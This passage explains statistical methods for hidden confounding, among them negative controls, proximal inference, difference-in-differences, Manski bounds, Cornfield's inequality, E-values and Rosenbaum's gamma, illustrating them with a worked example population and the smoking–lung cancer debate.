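Epidemiologists call W a negative control outcome, one that X can't affect but that shares the hidden causes of Y. A negative control exposure is a variable like Z, which can't affect Y but shares the hidden causes of X. Researchers used both to detect confounding before anyone proved that the two together could correct for it. Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology*, note that modern healthcare data routinely contain suitable variables.

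*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes an example from a study of older people. People vaccinated against flu were less likely to go into hospital during the flu season, but they were also less likely to do so, by almost the same amount, before the season began, when the vaccine could hardly have helped. The likely explanation is that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. Timing can also provide negative control exposures. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues suggest that in a study of air pollution and hospital admissions, pollution measured after the admissions could serve as one, because it can't have caused them.

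Detecting confounding requires fewer assumptions than correcting for it, but yields less. In the example population, the two groups differ by 0.48 in the mark and by 0.24 in the illness. The researcher can conclude that confounding explains the whole difference in illness (0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24) only after using Z to find that the slope of the bridge is 0.5.

*Negative controls* warns that a false association with a control may come from selection or measurement error, and that two errors in opposite directions can cancel, so that the control shows no association. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, advise researchers to decide beforehand what result would count as null and to list the hidden causes the control should share. They also describe using dozens of controls with no true effect to estimate how far a study's results typically stray from zero,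 then widening the study's error bars to match. This corrects for bias on average, assuming that the bias is normally distributed and that the bias in the result of interest resembles the bias in the controls.

### Finding proxies and extending their use

Much recent work combines proximal inference with other methods. Guo, Wen and Shpitser (2026), in *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding*, address the most common objection to the front-door formula, that a hidden cause of X and Y probably affects M too. They prove that two proxies for this cause can be enough to recover the effect of X. There may also be another hidden cause of X and Y, which needs no proxies if it doesn't affect M. They give three sets of assumptions under which this works and test them on simulated data.

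Bai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Path-Specific Inference*, ask how much prenatal care reduces premature births by preventing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Earlier analyses had suggested that care raises the risk of premature birth through pre-eclampsia. One possible reason is that care also prompts women to stop smoking, and withdrawal may make pre-eclampsia worse. Bai and colleagues separate out the route through smoking and use proxies to adjust for experiences such as violence and racism, which the birth records don't include.

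In practice, proxies may be weak. If Z had a probability of 0.55 in people with the trait and 0.45 in others, the difference Z makes to the frequency of W among people with the habit would fall from 0.53 to 0.05. That difference is the denominator of the bridge's slope, so errors in the slope would grow about tenfold, as they do with a weak instrument.

Others are trying to automate the choice of proxies. Tang and Wang (2026), in *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding*, train neural networks to divide the measured variables into Z, W and ordinary common causes. On one standard benchmark, their method's errors in estimating individual effects were 19 to 24 per cent smaller than those of the best competing method. But they concede that the training cannot confirm that the learned proxies are valid, because U is unobserved. The training also pushes Z to be unrelated to Y, whereas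 a valid Z is normally related to Y through U. That relation made Z useful in the example population.

*Contrastive Proxy Forests* (2026) avoids part of this problem by learning proxies from a separate pool of records that excludes both treatment and outcome. It guarantees completeness under stated conditions, but researchers still have to assume that certain kinds of record can serve as proxies. *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (2026) notes more generally that better estimation doesn't remove the need for causal assumptions, including exchangeability given U.

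### Before and after

An earlier measurement of the outcome is often the best negative control available, since X can't affect what has already happened. If the hidden cause stays the same over time, a researcher can use such a measurement without finding any other proxy. Suppose that a person's outcome at time t is

Yₜ = βXₜ + γU + λₜ + noise,

where λₜ stands for anything that affects everyone equally at that time. Subtracting the first measurement from the second gives

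Y₂ − Y₁ = β(X₂ − X₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁) + noise.

U has dropped out, no matter how strong it is or how closely it is related to X. Comparing people who took up X with people who didn't, as in the difference-in-differences design, then also removes λ and leaves β.

Suppose nobody in the example population has the habit in the first year, and people then take it up with the usual probabilities. In the second year everyone's risk of illness rises by 0.05, and the habit adds another 0.1.

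| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take up the habit | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Don't | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The groups differ by 0.34 in the second year alone, but their changes between the two years differ by 0.10, which is the true effect. In terms of the bridge, the researcher has used the first year's illness as W and assumed a slope of 1 instead of estimating it from Z.

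John Snow used repeated measurements to study cholera in Victorian London. Between the epidemics of 1849 and 1854, the Lambeth water company moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall company did not. Deaths rose from 2,261 to 2,458 in the districts that only Southwark and Vauxhall supplied. In the districts that both companies supplied, they fell from 3,905 to 2,547. Differences in poverty or crowding that stayed the same between the epidemics can't explain why deaths fell in one group of districts and rose in the other.

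The method relies on parallel trends, which means that without the treatment, the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups. If the trait added 0.5 to the risk in the second year instead of 0.4, the estimate would be 0.16. The extra 0.06 is the 0.1 change in the trait's effect times the 0.6 difference between the groups in how common the trait is.

Parallel trends also depends on the scale. A rise of 0.05 is a rise of 12 per cent for people who start at 0.42 and of 28 per cent for people who start at 0.18, so trends that are parallel in percentage points are not parallel in percentages. Researchers therefore need a reason to prefer one scale. If they have data from several earlier years, they can check whether the groups moved together then, which is good evidence but not proof that they would have continued to. The assumption can also fail when people take up X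 because of a recent change. Workers often enrol in job training after their earnings drop, for example, and many would have recovered anyway. Proximal inference can handle hidden causes that change over time, but it needs repeated measurements of the proxies.

### Many exposures at once

Yixin Wang and David Blei proposed in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019) that researchers who study many exposures together may not need separate proxies. One of their examples is how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. A film's genre affects both who appears in it and how much it earns, and the pattern of casts carries information about genre even if nobody recorded the genre.

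Wang and Blei's method, the deconfounder, fits a model in which an unobserved variable makes the exposures independent, and checks how well the model predicts exposures left out of the fitting. It then estimates the variable for each film and holds the estimate fixed as if it had been measured. They reasoned that if the model missed a hidden cause of several exposures, the exposures would still be dependent given the variable. They acknowledged that the method can't detect a hidden cause that affects only one exposure and the outcome, and assumed that there is none.

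D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, gave counterexamples and proved that, without further assumptions, the data don't determine the effects. Suppose there are four exposures, each equal to a hidden cause U plus its own noise, where U and the noise terms are normally distributed with variance 1. In one world, the outcome Y is U plus noise of variance 1, and the exposures have no effect. The best estimate of U is 0.2 times the sum of the exposures, so Y appears to rise by 0.2 for each unit of any exposure. In another world, U has no effect on Y, but each exposure raises Y by 0.2 per unit. If the noise in Y is normal with variance 1.2 in this second world, the observed data have the same distribution in both. The model of the exposures is also the same, so fitting it perfectly doesn't help. But raising all four exposures by one unit would leave Y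 unchanged in the first world and raise it by 0.8 in the second.

Holding the estimate of U fixed doesn't help either, because the estimate is calculated from the exposures, and the exposures can't all rise together once their sum is fixed.

Having more exposures does help in one respect, because with 99 of them instead of four, the false effect of each would be only 0.01. But Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Brandon Stewart have pointed out that ordinary regression on all the exposures also has this advantage, without the deconfounder. The false effect of raising all 99 together would be 0.99.

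Elizabeth Ogburn, Ilya Shpitser and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen found the error in the original proof. The proof infers that the exposures are exchangeable given the estimated variable because they are independent of one another given that variable. This doesn't follow, since independence among the exposures doesn't involve the outcome. Ogburn and colleagues also gave two counterexamples of their own. Wang and Blei replied in 2020 that these violate the assumptions of their theory, which they restated more precisely. The restated theory requires, among other things, that the exposures determine the hidden variable. This answers the counterexamples but makes the theory much narrower, because a variable that the exposures determine can't be held fixed while all of them change.

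D'Amour suggested returning to proxies. Given U, the other exposures are independent of the one under study, so each can serve as one of the two proxies the method needs. The other proxy must be independent of the outcome given U, and the exposures may not include one. In 2021, Wang and Blei similarly treated some exposures as proxies for the hidden cause they share with the rest. Researchers still have to know which exposures, or which other measurements, have no effect on the outcome.

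## Bounds and sensitivity analysis: how strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Researchers often can't work out the effect of X because they have no instrument, mediator or suitable proxies. Their data still exclude some values for the effect. Researchers can also calculate how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to produce the association they found.

### The range without assumptions

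In the original example population, where the habit is harmless, half the people have it. Across the whole population, 21 per cent have both the habit and the illness, and 9 per cent have only the illness.

Suppose a researcher who has never heard of the trait asks how many people would fall ill if everyone had the habit. The people who already have it contribute 0.21 to the rate. Nobody knows what would happen to the other half of the population, who might all stay well or all fall ill, so the rate lies between 0.21 and 0.71. By the same reasoning, the rate if nobody had the habit lies between 0.09 and 0.59. The effect of the habit is the difference between the two rates, so its lowest and highest possible values are

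0.21 − 0.59 = −0.38 and 0.71 − 0.09 = 0.62.

This interval has width 1, as it does for any outcome with two values. The rate with the habit is uncertain by P(not-X), the share of people without the habit. The rate without it is uncertain by P(X), and the two shares add up to 1. Without any data, the effect could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the data halve the range.

The interval also always includes zero. Its lower end is minus the share of people who have the habit or the illness but not both (0.29 + 0.09), and its upper end is the share who have both or neither (0.21 + 0.41). So without further assumptions, observational data can never show whether X causes Y or prevents it. A larger sample only makes the estimates of the two ends more precise.

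### Narrowing the range

The economist Charles Manski, who studied such bounds from around 1990, recommended adding assumptions one at a time to see what each contributes. In the example population they give these ranges:

| Assumption | Range for the effect |
|---|---|
| None | −0.38 to 0.62 |
| The risk of illness is between 0.1 and 0.5 for everyone, with or without the habit | −0.08 to 0.32 |
| The habit never prevents the illness | 0 to 0.62 |
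| People with the habit are at least as prone to the illness as other people | −0.38 to 0.24 |
| Both of the previous two | 0 to 0.24 |
| The two groups are exchangeable | 0.24 |

Exchangeability is the only assumption in the table that is false and the only one that yields a single number. The others give ranges that include the true effect, which is zero.

An instrument also narrows the range. In the version of the population where the habit adds 0.1 to the risk, a coin toss decided who got a leaflet promoting the habit. Without the leaflet data, the effect lies between −0.33 and 0.67. Because the toss is unrelated to the trait, the researcher can calculate one range from the people who got the leaflet and another from those who didn't, and keep only the values in both. This leaves −0.165 to 0.535, which is 0.70 wide. The width is the share of people with a leaflet who don't have the habit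 (0.35) plus the share without one who do (0.35). If everyone had done what the toss suggested, the width would be zero, as in a perfect randomised trial. Unlike the ratio usually calculated from an instrument, this range covers the effect in the whole population, and it stays valid even if the leaflet puts some people off the habit.

In a real study, estimates of the ends of the range are subject to sampling error. Chang, Miles and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting independence constraints for efficient estimation of bounds on causal effects*, reduce this error by using independences among the measured variables. If age and region are known to be independent, for example, researchers can multiply their separate shares instead of estimating how common each combination is. The independences can come from a causal graph that researchers already accept or from one found by the FCI algorithm.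 Chang and colleagues apply the method to the effect of a job training programme on earnings, among other cases. The method estimates the ends of the range more precisely, but it doesn't narrow the range itself.

Sensitivity analysis explores the values inside the range. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a direct method that grew out of the bounds. Suppose the people who actually have the habit would fall ill k times as often as the others if everyone had it, and also k times as often if nobody had it. When k is 1, the groups are exchangeable and the effect is 0.24. When k is 1.5, the illness rate would be 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.42 / 1.5 = 0.35 if everyone had the habit and 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.18 × 1.5 = 0.225 if nobody did, so the effect is 0.125. When k is 2.33, its true value here, the effect is zero.

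It is hard to judge whether a k of 2.33 is plausible, because k doesn't refer to any particular cause. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) suggests this kind of method for studies where researchers can't name the hidden cause or suspect many of them. When they have a particular cause in mind, they can ask experts how strong it might be. The most famous sensitivity analysis of a particular hidden cause concerned smoking.

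### Fisher's gene

By the late 1950s, many studies had found that smokers got lung cancer far more often than non-smokers. Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had introduced randomisation into experiments, was not convinced that smoking was the cause. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958) wrote that nineteen investigations had reached the same result but were "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". Only an experiment that forced randomly chosen teenagers to smoke would exclude other explanations, and nobody could run one.

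Fisher thought a common cause was the most likely explanation, and that "the obvious common cause to think of is the genotype". Inbred strains of mice differ in how often they get cancer, and he guessed that cigarette smokers, pipe smokers and non-smokers also differ in their genes. *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield 1999) reports that he later supported this with data on twins, in which smoking habits differed distinctly in 51 per cent of fraternal pairs but only 24 per cent of identical pairs.

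Fisher also objected that in the first British study, cancer patients were less likely than other patients to say they inhaled, which is odd if smoke causes the cancer. He argued too that lung cancer was increasing faster among men than among women, although women's smoking habits had changed more. That argument weakened when lung cancer deaths among American women rose steeply over the following decades. Fisher also considered whether an early stage of the cancer might irritate the lungs and lead people to smoke for comfort.

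### Cornfield's inequality

In 1959 Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues answered these and other objections in *Smoking and lung cancer* without trying to show that no such gene existed. They showed that if smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers only because of a gene, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

To see why, suppose that a trait U causes Y, that X has no effect on Y, and that U screens off X from Y. Write a₁ and a₀ for the share of people with U among those with and without X, and y₁ and y₀ for the risk of Y with and without U. Then

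P(Y | X) / P(Y | not-X) = [y₀ + (y₁ − y₀)a₁] / [y₀ + (y₁ − y₀)a₀].

Without the two y₀ terms at the front, the right-hand side would be a₁/a₀. Adding the same positive number to the top and bottom of a ratio above 1 brings it closer to 1, so

P(U | X) / P(U | not-X) ≥ P(Y | X) / P(Y | not-X).

In the example population, the trait is 4 times as common among people with the habit, and the illness is 2.33 times as common.

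The inequality is hard to satisfy when the observed ratio is large. Even if every smoker carried the gene, it could explain a ninefold risk only if at most 11 per cent of non-smokers carried it, however deadly it was. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, notes that heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, which would mean that fewer than 1 in 60 non-smokers could carry the gene.

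The gene must also multiply the risk of cancer at least ninefold. Smokers' risk can't exceed the risk of people with the gene, and non-smokers' risk can't be lower than the risk of people without it, so the observed ratio can't exceed y₁/y₀.

According to Schield, Fisher never replied. His twin data did not meet the challenge, because they suggest that genes influence smoking but not that any gene is nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. In 2008 three research teams found a genetic variant associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer, but each copy raised the odds of the disease by only about 30 per cent.

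The argument doesn't prove that smoking causes cancer, because a strong enough gene is logically possible. The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, whom Schield quotes, says that a ninefold risk only makes it difficult to think of a candidate for the hidden cause. He adds that small relative risks have more possible explanations but are not necessarily confounded. Cornfield and colleagues therefore relied on other evidence too. The critic Joseph Berkson had suggested that the studies began with unusually healthy non-smokers. If so, the difference in death rates should have shrunk as the studies went on, but it grew. Zwahlen reads the paper as an informal comparison of how probable each piece of evidence would be if smoking caused cancer and if it didn't.

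Cornfield and colleagues also derived the version for differences instead of ratios, the familiar product (a₁ − a₀)(y₁ − y₀), but thought it led to no useful conclusion. Schield disagrees, because it implies that the hidden cause must make a bigger difference to the risk than the observed one, which students can easily check. In one of Schield's examples, 3 per cent of patients die at a city hospital and 2 per cent at a rural one, while 3.8 per cent of patients in poor condition die and 1.2 per cent of those in good condition. Patients' condition therefore makes a big enough difference to account for the gap between the hospitals.

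Ding and VanderWeele (2014), in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, add that the larger of the two differences must be at least the square root of the observed difference. This is still a weak requirement for rare diseases. In one large American study, smokers' risk of dying of lung cancer was 10.7 times that of non-smokers, but only 0.094 percentage points higher. To explain this, one of the gene's two links would have to be at least 3 percentage points if measured by differences, but both would have to be at least 10.7 if measured by ratios. The requirement for differences also weakens if the gene has more than two forms, while the requirement for ratios does not, so Cornfield and colleagues had good reason to prefer ratios.

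### The bounding factor and the E-value

Cornfield's inequality treats each of the gene's links separately, so it allows a gene that is exactly nine times as common among smokers only if people without the gene never get lung cancer. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combine the two links into one condition. Let a be the largest factor by which any value of U is more common among people with X than among people without it. Let b be the largest factor by which the risk of Y differs between two values of U, among people who are alike in X. The bounding factor is

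B = ab / (a + b − 1),

and the true ratio of risks is at least the observed ratio divided by B.

The formula is easy to derive when X is harmless and U is either present or absent. Dividing the top and bottom of the earlier ratio by y₀, and writing a₁/a for a₀, gives

[1 + (b − 1)a₁] / [1 + (b − 1)a₁/a].

This increases with a₁, so it is largest when everyone with X has U. Setting a₁ = 1 gives B. Ding and VanderWeele prove that the bound holds for any number of hidden common causes, with any number of values, whether or not X has an effect of its own.

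In the example population, the trait is 4 times as common among people with the habit and multiplies the risk of illness by 5. The bounding factor is therefore (4 × 5) / (4 + 5 − 1) = 2.5. This exceeds the observed risk ratio of 2.33, so the trait can explain the whole association, and here it does. The observed ratio is a little below the bound because only 80 per cent of people with the habit have the trait.

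A researcher who doesn't know a and b can ask how large they would have to be if they were equal. Setting both to s and B to the observed ratio RR gives s² = RR(2s − 1), and the relevant solution is

s = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

VanderWeele and Ding named this number the E-value in 2017. For the example it is 2.33 + 1.76 = 4.10, so a hidden cause could explain the association by itself if it were 4.10 times as common among people with the habit and multiplied the risk of illness by 4.10. One of these two strengths can be lower if the other is higher. The trait's strengths of 4 and 5 are enough, and 4 and 4.2 would also have been enough. For the ninefold risk of smokers, the E-value is about 17.5.

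The same method applies when a hidden cause explains only part of an association. Ding and VanderWeele calculate that a hidden cause needs strengths of 4.44 to reduce a ratio of 2.5 to 1, but only 2.72 to reduce it to 1.5. Researchers can also calculate an E-value for the end of the error bars nearest to no effect. With 1,000 people from the example population, the error bars for the observed ratio run from about 1.9 to 2.9, and the E-value for the lower end is about 3.2.

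Ding and VanderWeele explain that "without assumptions" in their title applies only to statements about how strong a hidden cause would need to be. The further claim that no hidden cause is that strong is an assumption.

### Rosenbaum's gamma

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a method for studies that match each person who has X with a similar person who doesn't. Its parameter Γ (gamma) is the largest factor by which the odds of having X can differ between two people who are alike in everything measured. If a coin toss decides who has X, Γ is 1.

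Suppose we pair each of the 500 people in the example population who have the habit with one of the 500 who don't. In about 172 pairs, only the person with the habit falls ill, and in about 52, only the other person does. If the habit were harmless and there were no hidden cause, these 224 pairs would divide roughly evenly. A hidden cause could raise the probability that the ill person is the one with the habit to as much as Γ / (1 + Γ). When Γ is 2.5, this probability is 0.71, so a harmless habit would belong to the ill person in 160 of the 224 pairs on average, and in 172 or more less than 5 per cent of the time. The result therefore remains significant up to a Γ of about 2.5. More data in the same proportions would raise this limit only to 172 / 52, or about 3.3.

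The actual trait is far stronger than this. The odds of having the habit are 4 to 1 for people with the trait and 1 to 4 for people without it, so the true Γ is 16.

Γ limits only the link between the hidden cause and X. Rosenbaum's calculation allows the hidden cause to predict the illness almost perfectly, so it is more cautious than one that limits both links. Researchers who have good reason to think the hidden cause affects Y only weakly would do better to use the bounding factor.

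### How strong is plausible?

Whether an E-value of 4.10 is reassuring depends on what hidden causes might exist. Researchers often compare it with measured variables, a practice called benchmarking. Suppose the strongest measured cause of the illness is age, older people are 1.6 times as common among those with the habit, and they have 1.8 times the risk. The bounding factor for age is 1.6 × 1.8 / 2.4 = 1.2. A researcher might conclude that a hidden cause as strong as age could reduce the ratio only from 2.33 to 1.94.

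This reasoning would mislead in the example population, because the trait is a much stronger cause than age. Benchmarking works only if the hidden cause is no stronger than the measured ones. That may be a reasonable belief about a well-studied disease, since researchers have usually measured its strongest causes, but that reason doesn't apply to a newly discovered disease.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, add that the strength of a measured variable depends on which other variables are held fixed, and may differ between populations. They think sensitivity analysis helps most when researchers have adjusted for every known common cause or are missing just one. Several hidden causes together may be so strong that even a large E-value is poor evidence of causation.

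People matched on measured characteristics may still differ in hidden ones. Barrette, Higuera and Wherry (2024), in *Assessment of the E-value in the presence of bias amplification*, observe that researchers may assume otherwise, although this assumption is untestable and fails in realistic data. Holding some variables fixed can even increase the bias, as the earlier linear example showed. A larger bias in the same direction as the effect produces a larger E-value, so the result looks more secure when it is actually less secure.

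A Bayesian analysis assigns probabilities to different amounts of confounding instead of giving a single threshold. Suppose a researcher studying the example population thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of no confounding, a 30 per cent chance that confounding accounts for half of the observed difference of 0.24, and a 20 per cent chance that it accounts for all of it. The expected effect is then 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.156. All three possibilities fit the data equally well, so a million more observations would leave the probability of no effect at 20 per cent.

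The answer therefore depends heavily on the researcher's initial probabilities, but readers who disagree with those probabilities can see them and substitute others. Oganisian (2026), in *Stress-Testing Assumptions*, treats the hidden cause as a missing variable and gives code for standard software. The same approach covers mismeasured treatments and missing outcomes, which can bias a study as badly as a hidden cause. Oganisian says researchers still seldom use these methods because doing so takes specialist knowledge and there is little practical guidance.

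### Criticisms of the E-value

The E-value depends only on the reported ratio. If a careful study that measured fifty common causes and a careless one that measured none both report a ratio of 2, they have the same E-value. The E-value therefore adds no information to the ratio and only restates it in terms of how strong a hidden cause would have to be. VanderWeele and Mathur accept that readers have to interpret it in context, so they have never proposed a cut-off for a "large" E-value.

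Another criticism is that the E-value doesn't indicate how likely a hidden cause is to explain the association. Porotsky (2026), in *Inverse Confounding Analysis*, considers a study in which women who used antidepressants during pregnancy had 1.41 times the usual risk of miscarriage. Alcohol use was 10.25 times as common among them and was associated with 3.1 times the risk, so its bounding factor is about 2.6, which is large enough that alcohol could explain the association. Porotsky calculates every combination of rates that fits these ratios, given assumed figures for how common antidepressants, alcohol use and miscarriage are. Alcohol accounts for the whole association in only 16 per cent of them.

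This percentage depends on counting every combination as equally likely, an assumption Porotsky concedes nobody can test. The calculation is a Bayesian analysis with a particular prior, and a researcher who knew something about alcohol and miscarriage would choose a different prior.

Porotsky's second point is more useful in practice. Smoking was 2.06 times as common among the women who took antidepressants and was associated with 1.32 times the risk of miscarriage, which gives a bounding factor of only 1.14. The original analysis concluded that smoking was unlikely to explain the association. But b has to be the largest ratio within either group, women who took antidepressants or women who didn't, and 1.32 is the ratio among all women. Porotsky constructs figures with the same published ratios in which smoking explains the whole association. There, smoking multiplies the risk of miscarriage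 by about 15 among women who take antidepressants and lowers it among the other women. That is medically implausible, but it shows that researchers can't safely put a published ratio into the formula without checking what it measures.

Ramos objects that sensitivity analyses still assume that no hidden cause is wholly responsible for an association. The E-value does not require this assumption, since it is how strong a hidden cause would have to be to account for the whole association.

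### What published studies do

The E-value is easy to calculate, so it is easy to report without thinking. VanderWeele and Mathur discuss a survey by Manuel Blum, Yuan Jin Tan and John Ioannidis of 87 articles that reported E-values. Only 34 of the articles named a specific hidden cause that might matter, and 33 gave the E-value for the estimate but not for its confidence interval. Among the articles whose authors thought confounding was unlikely to affect the results, at least a quarter had an E-value of 1 for the confidence interval, meaning that the interval already included no effect.

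*Association between potentially inappropriate medications and 30-day outcomes among hospitalized older adults* reports that inappropriate use of a type of stomach-acid drug was associated with 1.39 times the risk of a bad outcome, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.89. The E-values were 2.12 for the estimate and 1.16 for the lower end of the interval, and the paper concludes that they support its findings. But a hidden cause that was only 1.16 times as common among patients given the drug, and that raised their risk by the same factor, would be enough to make the result compatible with no effect. A cause this weak is plausible, because doctors choose drugs according to how ill their patients are.

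Studies that don't report an E-value are often worse at addressing unmeasured confounding. Blum and colleagues also looked at 69 comparable articles without E-values from the same journals, and 52 did not discuss it.

Researchers may also report E-values only when they are large. VanderWeele and Mathur suspect this because the E-values in the survey were somewhat larger than those others had calculated for whole fields of research, including articles that reported none. They want journals to require some sensitivity analysis in every observational study that aims to show causation. They also want researchers to give E-values for the error bars, name the hidden causes that worry them and compare the E-values with the strength of measured variables. The Global Flourishing Study already calculates an E-value for every association it reports between an exposure and a later outcome, according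 to *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study*. This prevents researchers from choosing which E-values to publish, although readers still have to judge for each association whether a hidden cause of that strength is likely.
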